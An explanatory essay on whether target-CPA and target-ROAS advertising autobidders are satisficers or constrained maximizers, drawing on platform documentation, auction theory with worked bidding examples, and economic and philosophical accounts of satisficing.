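# Whether target-CPA and target-ROAS autobidders are satisficers or constrained maximizers

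## What target-CPA and target-ROAS bidders are told to do

Target CPA and target ROAS are settings in online advertising systems such as Google Ads and Microsoft Advertising. When an advertiser turns one on, software called an autobidder bids in each ad auction, and the advertiser sets one number instead of choosing bids by hand. For target CPA, that number is an average cost per acquisition, which is the amount spent on ads for each sale or sign-up. For target ROAS, it is a return on ad spend, which is the sales value the advertiser wants for each dollar spent on ads.

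Auction theorists usually model such a bidder as a constrained maximizer, which gets as much of its goal as its limits allow. But people also use the word "target" for a level that is good enough. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches that level, without trying to do better. A third candidate, the target tracker, steers average cost towards the set number from above or below, even when the cost could be lower. All three can produce the same results in ordinary conditions but different results when conversions get cheap.

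### From a target to a bid

When someone types a search or scrolls through a feed, the ads eligible for an open space compete for it in an auction, each with a bid. The highest bid does not always win. According to *Meta Ads Bidding in 2026* (Berberi, 2026), Meta multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the person will take the action the advertiser wants, adds scores for ad quality and value to the user, and gives the space to the ad with the largest total. In most Google campaigns, the winner pays only if the person clicks, according to *Explaining Target CPA* (Rijo, 2026).

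The advertiser wants conversions rather than clicks. A conversion is whatever action the advertiser has chosen to count, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an app install. As Rijo points out, a bidder given a target for newsletter sign-ups will buy very different traffic from one given the same target for paid orders.

Most clicks never lead to a conversion. The autobidder has to predict the share that do, called the conversion rate, before the click happens. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists the signals used in the prediction, including the person's device, location, language and browser, the hour of the day, and earlier visits to the advertiser's site. The words of the search also matter. A shoe retailer's ad may be eligible for both "leather boots" and "boot repairs", but the first search is more likely to end in a sale, so the autobidder can bid more for it.

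The bidder multiplies the target CPA by the predicted conversion rate to get a bid. If the target is $50 per conversion and the predicted rate is 4%, one conversion takes 25 clicks on average, so the bidder can bid about $2 a click. At a predicted rate of 1%, it can bid 50 cents. Rijo gives the same figures in euros and calls them a simplification, because Google does not publish its exact formula.

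CPA is money spent divided by conversions, so spending $1,000 for 20 conversions gives a CPA of $50. ROAS is conversion value divided by money spent. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* gives the example of an online shoe store that wants $5 of sales for each $1 of advertising, which is a target ROAS of 500%.

A ROAS target is the inverse of a cost target, since five dollars of sales per dollar of ads is 20 cents of ads per dollar of sales. If every order at the shoe store came to $100, a target ROAS of 500% would be a target CPA of $20. When each conversion is worth *v*, a ROAS of *R* is a CPA of *v/R*. Unlike a CPA target, a ROAS target gets stricter as it rises. And where orders differ in size, a ROAS bidder can pay twice as much for a likely $200 order as for an equally likely $100 order, while a CPA bidder treats them alike. Neither difference affects whether the bidder is a satisficer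 or a constrained maximizer, so most of what follows uses CPA, which has simpler arithmetic.

Besides the target, which controls the cost of each conversion, the advertiser sets a budget to control total spending. On Google, the budget is a daily average. Google may spend up to twice that amount on a given day, but it charges no more than 30.4 times that amount over a monthly billing cycle.

### Two instructions on one help page

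Google's current help page, *About Target CPA bidding*, first says that the strategy sets bids "to get as many conversions or customer actions as possible". Further down, it says Google will try to "keep your cost per conversion equal to the target CPA you ...".

On its own, the first sentence describes a maximizer. If the target is added as a limit on average cost per conversion, an average of $8 against a target of $10 is acceptable as long as the bidder could not have won more conversions within the limit. The second sentence describes an agent that tries to hit the target. Nothing in it requires more conversions, and an average of $8 misses the target by as much as an average of $12.

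The two instructions often produce the same average cost. Each additional conversion tends to cost more than the last, so a bidder that pushes for volume keeps buying until its average reaches $10, which is also the average a tracker would aim for. An average of exactly $10 against a $10 target is therefore poor evidence for either description.

The instructions conflict when a limit, such as a budget, stops the bidder from buying more conversions. Suppose a bidder with a budget of $1,000 and a target of $10 could spend its whole budget on either 125 conversions at $8 each or 100 at $10 each. It should choose the 125 according to the first sentence of the help page, but the 100 according to the second.

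Google tries to combine the two in an example where, with a target of $10, the system will seek "as many conversions as possible within your budget at $10 USD on average". If the average must be exactly $10, this leaves very little to maximize. The number of conversions equals spending divided by average cost, so the bidder can get more conversions only by spending more, and the $1,000 budget buys exactly 100. But "at $10" can also be read as "at no more than $10", which would let the bidder maximize conversions and take the 125. The phrase "within your budget" is recent. The March 2026 version of Google's *About Target CPA bidding* gives the same example without it.

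Google's other pages are no more consistent. The glossary entry, Google's *Target CPA bidding*, says the strategy gets as many conversions as possible "at" the target. For ROAS, Google aims to maximize conversion value while trying to achieve an average return "equal to your target", and the developer reference page, Google's *MaximizeConversionValue*, says the strategy maximizes revenue "while averaging" the target. Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding*, which covers the sister strategy with a budget and no target, comes closest to describing a tracker. It says target strategies aim for the average the advertiser set, "rather than spending your full budget to maximize conversions". Yet a note about Demand Gen campaigns on Google's Target CPA page refers to "target CPA limits" to which ads "adhere", and a bidder may stay under a limit.

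Google writes its help pages for people setting up campaigns, so "equal to" may be loose shorthand for "not above". Its definition of the target, "the average amount you'd like to pay for a conversion", is also a little odd, since few advertisers who would like to pay $50 would object to paying $40. But the two-sided wording recurs across the help pages. And when Google explains why actual costs drift from the target, it lists only unintended causes: changes to the advertiser's site or ads, stiffer competition, and conversion rates that turn out higher or lower than predicted. It doesn't mention the bidder finding a cheaper way to use the money and taking it.

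The wording doesn't specify whether a bidder that could come in under the target uses the difference to get more conversions or gives it up.

### From a maximum to an average and back again

The first version of the product, Conversion Optimizer, clearly asked advertisers for a maximum CPA. Google's *New CPA bidding product available* (2007) announced a trial of the tool in September 2007. The tool used the advertiser's maximum to calculate a bid per click for each auction, and the advertiser still paid by the click. Google tried to keep the cost of each conversion below the maximum but warned that costs could exceed it if fewer clicks converted than predicted. A campaign needed 300 conversions in the previous 30 days to qualify. Some advertisers evidently mistook the maximum for an average, because Google's *Top Conversion Optimizer tips* (2008) reminds them that the tool works on "a maximum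 CPA, not an average CPA".

In May 2010, Google began letting advertisers enter the average they would like to pay per acquisition instead of the most they would pay (*Target CPA Bidding*, 2010). Google's stated reason was that many customers had said they were used to thinking in averages. Advertisers who preferred to set a maximum could still do so.

Suppose three conversions are available at expected costs of $30, $50 and $70. A bidder with a maximum of $50 per conversion buys the first two, at an average of $40. A bidder with a target average of $50 can buy all three, because the $30 conversion offsets the $70 one. An advertiser who kept the same figure but switched from a maximum to an average could therefore expect more conversions at a higher average cost.

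In those years Google still advertised lower costs as a benefit. Its 2010 announcement credited Conversion Optimizer with an average of 21% more conversions and a 14% lower CPA. Google's *Get more powerful bid automation with new DoubleClick Search Smart Bidding* (2016) introduced the name Smart Bidding for all its conversion-based automated bidding, and reported that recent improvements had brought users of Target CPA and Target ROAS an average of 16% more conversions "at the same or better ROI" (return on investment). Both sets of figures are Google's own. By writing "same or better", Google treats beating the target as a success, as one would if the target were a limit.

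Google went further in that direction with its next change. Thavornvanit (2021), in *A change to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized*, announced that Target CPA would become an optional field in "Maximize conversions", and Target ROAS an optional field in "Maximize conversion value". The older options were to disappear from the menu for single Search campaigns within weeks of Google's *Updates to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized* (2021), published that July. The new labels followed the standard form of constrained maximization, with the goal in the strategy's name and the target as an added condition, but Thavornvanit wrote that behaviour would stay the same.

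In June 2026 Google made Target CPA and Target ROAS separate strategies again, which its *Changes to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized for Search campaigns* describes as "purely a visual change". In a post for developers that month, Google (2026) explained that it wanted to distinguish more clearly between goals about volume and goals about targets. Google also wrote there that bidding behaviour "remains exactly the same", but that campaigns with a target would focus on achieving it and would not lower their bids to maximize volume when the budget was tight, which is hard to reconcile with a visual change. The relabelling did not change bidding behaviour, but the update described in Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* did. From 17 August, budget-limited campaigns that had been beating their targets began to deliver closer to them.

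Google changed the labels twice, in opposite directions, and each time told advertisers that the bidding itself had not changed. A strategy's name is therefore weak evidence about whether the bidder is a satisficer or a constrained maximizer.

### Averages at Microsoft, limits at Meta

Microsoft's *Budget and Bid Strategies*, a guide for developers, describes the target as an average to hold. The advertiser sets a budget and a target 30-day average CPA, and the system sets bids "to get you to this average", trying to keep cost per conversion "in line with your target". The guide describes target ROAS in the same way. It does not use the one-sided phrase "not higher than" for target CPA, but it does for Enhanced CPC, an older strategy that adjusts bids the advertiser has set by hand. Under that strategy, Microsoft tries to make sure that the average cost per click "is not higher than your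 bid".

Microsoft's other documents don't keep to that distinction, so it probably isn't deliberate. The technical page for the same setting, *TargetCpaBiddingScheme Data Object*, describes the target as a figure for Microsoft to use "to maximize conversions". *New bid strategies for Audience ads and other product updates* (November 2023) lists a target CPA among the optional "guardrails", which are plainly limits, on a strategy that maximizes conversions within a budget. With *Negative keywords for PMax and other product news for March 2026* (2026), Microsoft made both targets optional settings inside its Maximize strategies, much as Google had done in 2021. Google reversed its own change three months after Microsoft's. Microsoft's wording is loose even about budgets. In a single guide, it promises always to respect the "budget limit" and warns that the budget "is a target" which actual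 spending may exceed.

Meta describes its targets much more like limits. Its nearest equivalent to a target CPA is the cost cap. Meta's *Bid Strategy* says the system seeks as many results as possible and "strives to meet" the advertiser's chosen cost per result, but doesn't guarantee it. The word "cap" implies a limit, even though "meet" is ambiguous, and Meta warns that a campaign may leave part of its budget unspent once it hits the cap. Meta's *Bidding overview* tells advertisers to enter the maximum they are willing to pay and to expect an actual cost "usually around or less than" that amount. The ROAS setting is even more explicit, because advertisers enter a minimum return in a field called `roas_average_floor`. A higher return means a lower cost per dollar of sales, so a floor on ROAS limits cost as a cap on CPA does.

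Meta also used to offer a strategy called `target_cost`. It has retired that strategy and now directs advertisers who used it to the cost cap.

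## The constrained maximizer and the bids it makes

Auction theorists treat a target CPA as an upper limit on average cost, much as Meta treats its cost cap. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019), by three Google researchers, gave the problem what became its standard form. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field by a larger group of Google researchers, uses essentially the same form.

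### One goal and two limits

Take a list of ad auctions. For each one, *v* is the number of conversions the bidder expects from winning (usually a small fraction), *p* is the price of winning, and *x* is 1 if the bidder wins and 0 if it loses. With a target *T* and a budget *B*, the bidder's problem is to

maximize Σ *v·x*

subject to Σ *p·x* ≤ *T* · Σ *v·x* (the target)

and Σ *p·x* ≤ *B* (the budget),

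where Σ means adding up over all the auctions. Dividing the target line by the number of conversions gives the more familiar version, in which average cost per conversion is at most *T*. For a ROAS target, *v* becomes the predicted sales value and *T* the spending allowed per dollar of sales.

Cost does not appear in the first line, so this bidder ranks outcomes by conversions alone. It is indifferent between 19 conversions for $190 and 19 for $100, as long as both fit within its limits. Theorists call it a value maximizer. When the survey analyses competing bidders, it gives any agent that breaks its target or budget a score of minus infinity, so no number of extra conversions could make up for breaking a limit.

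A budget is a fixed sum, but the spending a target allows grows with each conversion. At a target CPA of $10, each conversion raises the spending limit by $10, so conversions that cost less than $10 can offset ones that cost more.

The formulation is still in use. *TUGB* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) states the same problem, with the same two limits, for the system that bids on advertisers' behalf in search ads at the Chinese retailer JD.com.

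### From the limits to a bid

To solve the problem, theorists let *x* take any value between 0 and 1, as if the bidder could buy part of an auction. This makes the problem a linear programme, which can be solved by a standard method. The survey notes that when there are many auctions, nearly all the *x*'s come out as 0 or 1 anyway.

The method replaces each limit with a charge. Let *α* be the charge for each dollar by which spending exceeds *T* per conversion, and *β* the charge for each dollar over the budget. Both charges are in conversions, and dollars under a limit earn a credit at the same rate. The bidder now maximizes a single sum, the Lagrangian:

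Σ *v·x* + *α*(*T* · Σ *v·x* − Σ *p·x*) + *β*(*B* − Σ *p·x*)

Gathering the terms that belong to the same auction gives

Σ *x*·[*v*(1 + *αT*) − (*α* + *β*)*p*] + *βB*

The last term is the same whatever the bidder buys, so the bidder can take the auctions one at a time. Winning an auction adds to the sum if the square bracket is positive, which is the case whenever

*p* < *v*(1 + *αT*) / (*α* + *β*)

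The right-hand side is the most the bidder should pay for that auction, and the bidder uses it as its bid.

The remaining task is to find the charges that keep the bidder within both limits when it maximizes this sum. Any limit with room to spare then has a charge of zero. If only the target binds, *β* is zero and the bid becomes *v*(*T* + 1/*α*). If only the budget binds, *α* is zero and the bid is *v*/*β*. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) derives the budget-only formula the same way for campaigns with no cost target, and shows that a positive charge means the bidder spends its whole budget.

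Because *α* is positive when the target binds, the bidder offers more than *T* per expected conversion. Rijo's simplified rule multiplies the conversion rate by *T* alone, so its bids are too low for a constrained maximizer with an ample budget. With a $50 target and a 4% conversion rate, that rule gives a bid of $2 a click. If 1/*α* were $25, the optimal bid would be 4% of $75, or $3.

In every case, the bid is also *v* multiplied by a number that is the same for all auctions. The bidder buys in order of price per expected conversion, cheapest first. The target and the budget determine only how high a price it will pay, and the tighter of the two sets the bid.

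The charges are also shadow prices. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) defines the shadow price of a constraint as the change in the best attainable result when the limit rises by one unit. It adds that for small units this works like a derivative. Here *β* is the number of extra conversions the bidder would get from one more dollar of budget, and *α* is the number of extra conversions it would get if its total spending could exceed the target's allowance by one dollar. A slack limit has a shadow price of zero because loosening it gains nothing.

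### Conversions at one-dollar steps

Suppose one conversion is for sale at each whole-dollar price, starting at $1. Each purchase is certain to produce a conversion, so *v* is 1 throughout. The target is $10. The last column of the table shows how much of the $10 allowance per conversion the bidder has left.

| Conversions bought | Price of the last one | Total spending | Average cost | Allowance left over |
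|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 | $15 | $3.00 | $35 |
| 10 | $10 | $55 | $5.50 | $45 |
| 15 | $15 | $120 | $8.00 | $30 |
| 19 | $19 | $190 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 20 | $20 | $210 | $10.50 | −$10 |

With an ample budget, the constrained maximizer buys 19 conversions for $190. The first nine cost less than $10 each and together come to $45 less than they would at the $10 target. The tenth costs exactly $10. The next nine cost between $11 and $19 each and use up the $45. A twentieth would raise the average to $10.50, above the target.

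The bid that produces this result is $19, so *T* + 1/*α* is 19 and *α* is 1/9. If the bidder had to spend a dollar less than the allowance, it would have to give up a ninth of its last conversion, because that conversion costs $9 more than the $10 it adds to the allowance. Loosening the limit by a dollar would buy only a tenth of the next conversion, which costs $20, or $10 more than it adds. *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* calls such a pair the "selling" and "buying" shadow prices of a constraint. The gap comes from the one-dollar steps in conversion cost and makes no practical difference, since any bid from $19 up to just under $20 wins the same 19 conversions.

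Raising the target itself from $10 to $11 has a larger effect, because it lets the bidder spend another dollar for every conversion. The bidder then buys 21 conversions for $231. The two extra conversions cost $20 and $21, roughly twice the new target.

If the budget is cut to $55, the bidder buys the ten cheapest conversions at an average of $5.50 and runs out of money. The budget binds, *α* is zero, and the bid of $10 comes from a *β* of 1/10. Changing the target to $8 or $50 would not affect any purchase, because the target binds only below $5.50. Nothing in the programme would push the average cost up from $5.50 towards $10, yet Google's August 2026 update moved budget-limited campaigns in that direction.

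JD.com's bidder learns from a score with the same one-sided shape. For campaigns with a strict target, Yuan and colleagues multiply the number of conversions by the ratio of target to actual CPA, raised to a fixed power, but never let that multiplier exceed 1. The score therefore penalizes a CPA above the target without rewarding one below it. With a power of 2, buying 18 conversions in the example would score 18, 19 would score 19, and 20 at $10.50 each would score about 18.1. A steep penalty replaces the absolute limit, but the best choice is still 19.

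### Why the auction has to be truthful

The derivation gives the highest price worth paying in each auction. But the bidder must bid before it learns the price, and in some auctions the bid affects the price.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that bids the most it is willing to pay wins every auction that costs less than that and none that cost more, and its high bid doesn't raise the price it pays. The second-price auction is the simplest truthful auction. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) defines a truthful auction as one in which a profit-maximizing bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it.

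The Lagrangian gives a value maximizer's problem the same form as a profit maximizer's, even though the bidder isn't seeking profit. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang, 2022) makes this step explicit. Once the constraint is included in the objective, the bidder maximizes an inflated value minus the payment, and because the auction is truthful, its best bid is that inflated value. In the example, the target bidder behaves in each auction like a profit maximizer who values a conversion at $19.

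In first-price auctions, a single multiplier no longer finds the best bids, because the winner pays its own bid and the best bid depends on the competition in each auction. Suppose the prices of $1, $2, $3 and so on are the highest rival bids, and that matching a rival is enough to win. A bidder that offers $19 in every auction would win 19 conversions and pay $19 for each, almost double its $10 target. If it has to make the same offer in every auction, it can offer at most $10, which buys ten conversions for $100. But if it could predict the rival bids, it could match each one and still get all 19 conversions for $190. According to the survey, Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020.

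When a page has several ad positions, bidding the highest acceptable price can win a worse position in a generalized second-price auction, where each winner pays the next bid down. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second 80, a bidder will pay at most $10 a click, and its two rivals bid $8 and $4. If it bids $10, it gets the top position at $8 a click and pays $200 less than the most it would accept for those clicks. In second place it would pay $4 a click, $480 less than its maximum. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which is truthful, also gives it the top position but charges it only for the value the other bidders lose because it takes part. That comes to $4.80 a click, $520 less than its maximum, so the top position is the best one at that bid.

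The 2019 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues proves the general result that the bid formula is guaranteed to be near-optimal if and only if the auction is truthful. In a truthful auction, the formula comes within two ad impressions per constraint of the best attainable result, so within four for a bidder with a target and a budget. It may also overshoot each limit by up to the same number of impressions. If the auction isn't truthful, it will place the ad for some bids in a different position from the one the linear programme would choose, and the guarantee fails.

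The bidder's goal and two limits are the same in a first-price auction as in a truthful one. Only the bid formula depends on truthfulness, so a bidder that departs from the formula in a first-price auction may still be a constrained maximizer.

The proof also holds rival bids fixed, but real rivals react. In an example from Alimohammadi and colleagues, two advertisers compete for four searches in second-price auctions. With a budget of $20, the first advertiser may end up with two of the searches. If it tells its bidder that the budget is only $10, it wins three, because the bidders reach a different equilibrium, where each still does the best it can against the other's bids but the rival's bids are about three-quarters lower. "As much as its limits allow" therefore means as much as they allow given everyone else's bids, and a tighter limit can sometimes leave the advertiser with more.

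### A bidder that counts money

Economists traditionally assume that bidders maximize profit, the value of what they win minus what they pay. The survey's general objective is value minus *λ* times payments, where *λ* is 0 for a value maximizer and 1 for a profit maximizer.

If the profit maximizer faces the same one-dollar steps and a conversion is worth $10 to it, the last column of the table shows its profit. Profit reaches $45 at nine conversions, stays there at ten because the tenth costs exactly what it is worth, and then falls. So the profit maximizer bids $10, buys ten conversions for $55 and keeps $45. The target bidder buys 19 and keeps nothing, because the last nine each cost more than $10 and their combined losses use up the $45.

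*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes the value maximizer's rule as choosing the largest multiplier that keeps this surplus from going negative. In the example, the profit maximizer uses a multiplier of 1 and bids $10, while the target bidder uses a multiplier of 1.9. Every purchase at a price between those two bids loses money on its own.

An advertiser who sets the target at a conversion's full worth therefore makes no profit. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives the advertiser's profit under a binding target as (worth − *T*) × conversions, which is zero when the target equals the worth, however many conversions the software finds. A lower target can restore the profit. In the example, a target of $5.50 makes the value maximizer stop at ten conversions and leaves the advertiser with the same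 $45. But the advertiser has to know the price list to choose $5.50, and has to choose again if prices change, whereas a bid of $10 needs no adjusting as long as a conversion is worth $10.

A profit maximizer can have a target too. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares its bid with the value maximizer's. If *w* is the value of a conversion, *T* is the target cost per conversion and *m* is the multiplier on the target constraint, the value maximizer bids (*mT* + *w*)/*m* per expected conversion and the profit maximizer bids (*mT* + *w*)/(*m* + 1). The added 1 appears because the profit maximizer subtracts spend in its objective. It makes the profit maximizer's bid a weighted average of *T* and *w*, so the bid never exceeds the larger of the two.

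If a conversion is worth $30 and the target is $10, a profit maximizer would buy 30 conversions without the target, but the target limits it to 19, the same number the value maximizer buys. In this example, the two differ only when a conversion is worth less than $19. An advertiser with high margins and a strict target would see no difference between them, and neither would an outsider looking at the campaign's results. The $55 budget also hides the difference, because both bidders then buy the same ten conversions.

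Advertisers presumably care about profit, so it is a little puzzling that they would choose software that doesn't optimize for it. Anagnostides and colleagues offer several reasons. Firms often fix an ad budget first and then try to make the most of it, and they may not know what a click or an impression is worth in money. They can also check afterwards whether the average met the target, while checking that a bidder maximized profit requires working out what other bids would have won. The survey adds that managers who set the goals and staff who run the ads may have slightly different interests, and that a volume goal with clear limits is safer to delegate than "maximize profit".

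Mehta and Perlroth argue that a target can protect a profit-minded advertiser from a platform that might raise its reserve price, the lowest price it will accept, after seeing the bids. If the advertiser in the example bids $10 outright, the platform can set the reserve at $10, collect $100 for the ten conversions and leave no profit. If the advertiser instead sets a target of $5.50 and the platform sets the reserve at $5.50, the five conversions that used to cost $1 to $5 now cost $5.50 each. They no longer bring the average down enough for the bidder to buy more expensive ones, so it buys only those five, and the platform's revenue falls from $55 to $27.50. The argument depends on the advertiser distrusting the platform, and Mehta and Perlroth, who both work at Google, point out that audits and repeated dealings reduce the problem. Still, it shows that an advertiser who uses a value-maximizing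 bidder may be trying to maximize profit.

### When neither limit binds

According to the survey, a value maximizer usually reaches either its budget or its target, unless spending more would get it nothing more. If the bidder has money left and its average cost per conversion is below the target, it can buy at least a little more at a price somewhat above the target without breaking either limit. Since only conversions count, it should. The same argument applies after each purchase until one of the limits stops it or nothing is left to buy.

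Mehta and Perlroth prove a stronger version for a bidder with a target and no budget, in which the target always binds. Their proof assumes that conversions are spread smoothly across all prices, with no gaps and no upper limit. If the example's conversions were spread evenly in this way, buying all those priced up to *b* would cost an average of *b*/2 per conversion, so the bidder would buy up to a price of exactly $20, twice its target.

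In real markets, conversions come in whole units and supply is finite, so a bidder may stop short of its limits. With a budget of $60, the bidder in the example buys ten conversions and has $5 left, which isn't enough for the eleventh. If instead only 12 conversions were on sale and neither limit was binding, it would buy all 12 for $78, an average of $6.50 each. Both shadow prices would then be zero, and the bid formula would divide by zero. An undefined bid makes some sense here, because any bid of $12 or more would win all 12.

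A campaign that comes in under its target with money to spare could therefore be run by a value maximizer that has bought every conversion available. But if the bidder stops at ten conversions when it could buy an eleventh for $11, it isn't maximizing conversions within a $10 target. It could be a profit maximizer for which a conversion is worth $10, or a satisficer for which ten conversions are enough.

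## The satisficer and what counts as good enough

A bidder that stops at ten conversions, when an eleventh would fit within its target, behaves as if ten were enough. Whether it is a satisficer depends on what the word means. The term began in economics as a description of how people choose when they can't compare every option. Economists, moral philosophers and AI researchers have since used it inconsistently, and a target-CPA bidder fits some of these uses much better than others.

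### Stopping at the first acceptable option

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the standard theory requires too much of a decision maker. To maximize, a person has to put a value on every possible outcome and know which outcomes each option could lead to, often with their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they often sort outcomes into just two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. A year later he coined the word "satisfice", from "satisfy" and "suffice".

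One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Sorting prices only into acceptable and unacceptable ignores that this seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon answered that offers may come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and takes the first that reaches the acceptable price. He added that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, the two classes may be a fair approximation of the seller's full scale of preferences.

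An autobidder's bid looks a lot like the seller's acceptance price. If it bids $19 per conversion, it buys everything offered at $19 or less and nothing above that. But the seller has one house and stops after one sale, while the autobidder continues to the next auction and gives the next conversion the same value as the last.

Finding a stopping point requires comparing whole bidding plans instead of single auctions. In the example from the last section, where one conversion is for sale at each whole-dollar price, a bidder might try bids in $5 steps and settle on the first whose average cost is within the $10 target. If it starts at $5 and works up, it stops at $5, with five conversions at an average of $3. If it starts at $30 and works down, it rejects $30, $25 and $20, then settles on $15, with 15 conversions at an average of $8. A constrained maximizer gets 19 conversions wherever it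 starts. Simon noticed that chess players also tend to adopt the first forced mate they find, which is hard to predict without knowing the order in which they look.

Simon also explained the idea through linear programming, the method behind the bid formula. A feasible programme satisfies all its inequalities, and the optimal programme is the feasible one with the highest payoff. Simon's satisficer gives up looking for the highest payoff and adds one more inequality, which requires the payoff to reach a set amount. For a target-CPA bidder, this would mean deleting the line "maximize Σ *v·x*" and adding

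Σ *v·x* ≥ *N*

where *N* is a sufficient number of conversions. If *N* is 15 and the budget is ample, the bidder could buy the 15 cheapest conversions for $120. It could also skip the first two and buy those priced from $3 to $17 for $150, because their average is exactly $10. Both plans pass, and nothing in the inequalities ranks one above the other. The standard autobidding problem has no *N*, and it keeps the line that *N* would replace.

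Aspiration levels also change, according to Simon, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. A target CPA may well express the advertiser's aspiration, but it stays fixed until the advertiser changes it. If every price in the example halved, Simon's satisficer might soon expect a lower cost. The value maximizer would keep its $10 target and buy 39 conversions instead of 19.

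### The best answer to a simpler problem

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon used "satisfice" more broadly. He said people can satisfice either by finding satisfactory solutions for a fairly realistic world or by finding "optimum solutions for a simplified world". He and three colleagues had studied a factory that faces uncertain demand and can steady its production by holding stock. If every cost is a quadratic function, the best production rule is linear and needs only the average forecast of sales. Because the model simplifies the factory, its optimal rule is at best satisfactory in practice.

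An autobidder satisfices in the sense that it optimizes for a simplified model of the world. Its bid formula is optimal if the predicted conversion rates are right, the auctions are truthful and rivals don't react, but none of these assumptions is quite true. A route planner that ignores roadworks also satisfices in this sense, as does almost any optimizer in practical use. This sense concerns the gap between a model and the world, so we can't use it to determine whether the agent would take more if it could.

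Improving a bidder's predictions would show whether it is a satisficer or a value maximizer. If better predictions revealed one more conversion for sale at $10, the value maximizer would buy it and have 20 for $200, still within its target. A satisficer for which 15 conversions are enough would not buy it, even with the better predictions.

Ordinary campaign results may not show whether a bidder is a satisficer or a value maximizer. In the lecture, Simon quotes the economist Gary Becker, who pointed out that people buy less of something when its price rises under many different decision rules, including irrational ones. At the original prices, a satisficer that wants only ten conversions buys ten, while the value maximizer buys 19. If every price doubles, the value maximizer buys nine conversions for $90. The satisficer also buys nine, because ten would cost an average of $11, which is above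 the target. An advertiser could see a difference between them only when conversions are cheap enough for the value maximizer to buy more than ten.

### Counting the cost of looking

Economists usually reply to Simon that stopping early can be the best policy if searching further takes time or money. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, considered a buyer collecting quotes when half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. The expected lowest price is $2.50 with one quote, $2.25 with two, about $2.13 with three, and about $2.06 with four, so each extra quote saves half as much as the one before.

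Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of searching further equals its expected return. In his example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. If each quote takes ten cents' worth of the buyer's time, the buyer stops after three, even though all three will be $3 one time in eight. This maximizes the buyer's expected savings minus the cost of searching, though an observer might think the buyer had settled for good enough.

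Even a fixed acceptance level can come from maximizing. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) showed that, under its assumptions, the best way to search among sources with different properties is to work out reservation prices in advance and use them to decide when to stop.

Simon himself had made a similar point in an appendix to the 1955 paper. A house seller's best acceptance price on any day equals the price the seller can expect by waiting. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third day. The third day's offer will average $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. A seller who reaches the second day with the house unsold can therefore expect $16,250 on average, which makes $16,250 the acceptance price for the first day. The seller takes the first offer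 that reaches that day's acceptance price, as a satisficer would.

Simon didn't think this made the two theories the same, because his claim was about which calculations people can actually carry out. The seller needs almost complete knowledge of future offers to calculate the best acceptance price. Simon suggested that a real seller starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities. He later allowed that aspiration levels that adapt this way might match optimal choice in the long run.

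Search costs are a weaker explanation for an autobidder that stops early. The software has to score auctions anyway, and comparing one more presumably costs almost nothing next to a conversion worth several dollars. Such a small cost could hardly explain why a bidder would stop at ten conversions when it has $45 of its allowance left and the next one costs $11. Experiments cost more, because a bidder learns what higher bids would win partly by placing them with the advertiser's money. A maximizer that accounted for this expense might reasonably stop before it reached 19 conversions.

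### Refusing something better for nothing

Search costs give a person a reason to stop searching, but moral philosophers have asked whether it can be right to settle for less without such a reason. The debate grew out of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcome. The usual form of consequentialism requires people to bring about the best outcome they can, which many find too demanding. In the 1980s, Michael Slote defended a version in which an act can sometimes be right because its outcome is good enough, even if a better one was available. His examples include people who turn down a snack that would do them good, or who sell their home for less than they could get.

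Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that most defences of satisficing, including Slote's, defend something else. He compares two hypothetical people who take less of a good than they could. Mary wants as much as she can get, but takes less because getting more would violate someone's rights. Tucker calls this motivated submaximization. Suzy takes less because a certain amount gets her what she really wants, and only she is a satisficer. Tucker assumes that both know all their options and how they rank, so neither takes less out of ignorance. He also excludes people who settle for less as a way of getting more. Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan had argued that a person might do best overall by forming a habit of accepting the good enough, but Tucker thinks such a person is still trying to get the most.

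Like Mary, a constrained maximizer stops because of a constraint, not because what it has is good enough. It passes up the twentieth conversion only because of the target, and would buy it if the target were lifted. The resemblance isn't perfect, since Mary cares about the rights she respects, while the target is just a number in the bidder's programme.

To resemble Suzy, a bidder would have to refuse a conversion that it could buy without losing anything its objective includes. A value maximizer could buy an eleventh conversion at $11 without such a loss, because its objective doesn't include money, but a profit maximizer that values a conversion at $10 would lose a dollar. So a bidder that stops at ten is satisficing in Tucker's sense only if its objective includes nothing but conversions, which an outsider can't tell from its purchases alone.

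Critics find such refusals hard to defend. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of the theory and finds that each lets people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. If ten conversions are enough, a bidder that has ten may ignore an eleventh or even block it, for instance by excluding the search term that would have produced it. Tucker thinks the three most prominent objections to satisficing fail, but he also finds no good argument for it. An advertiser who asked for as many conversions as possible could object more simply that software that blocked affordable ones would be ignoring the request.

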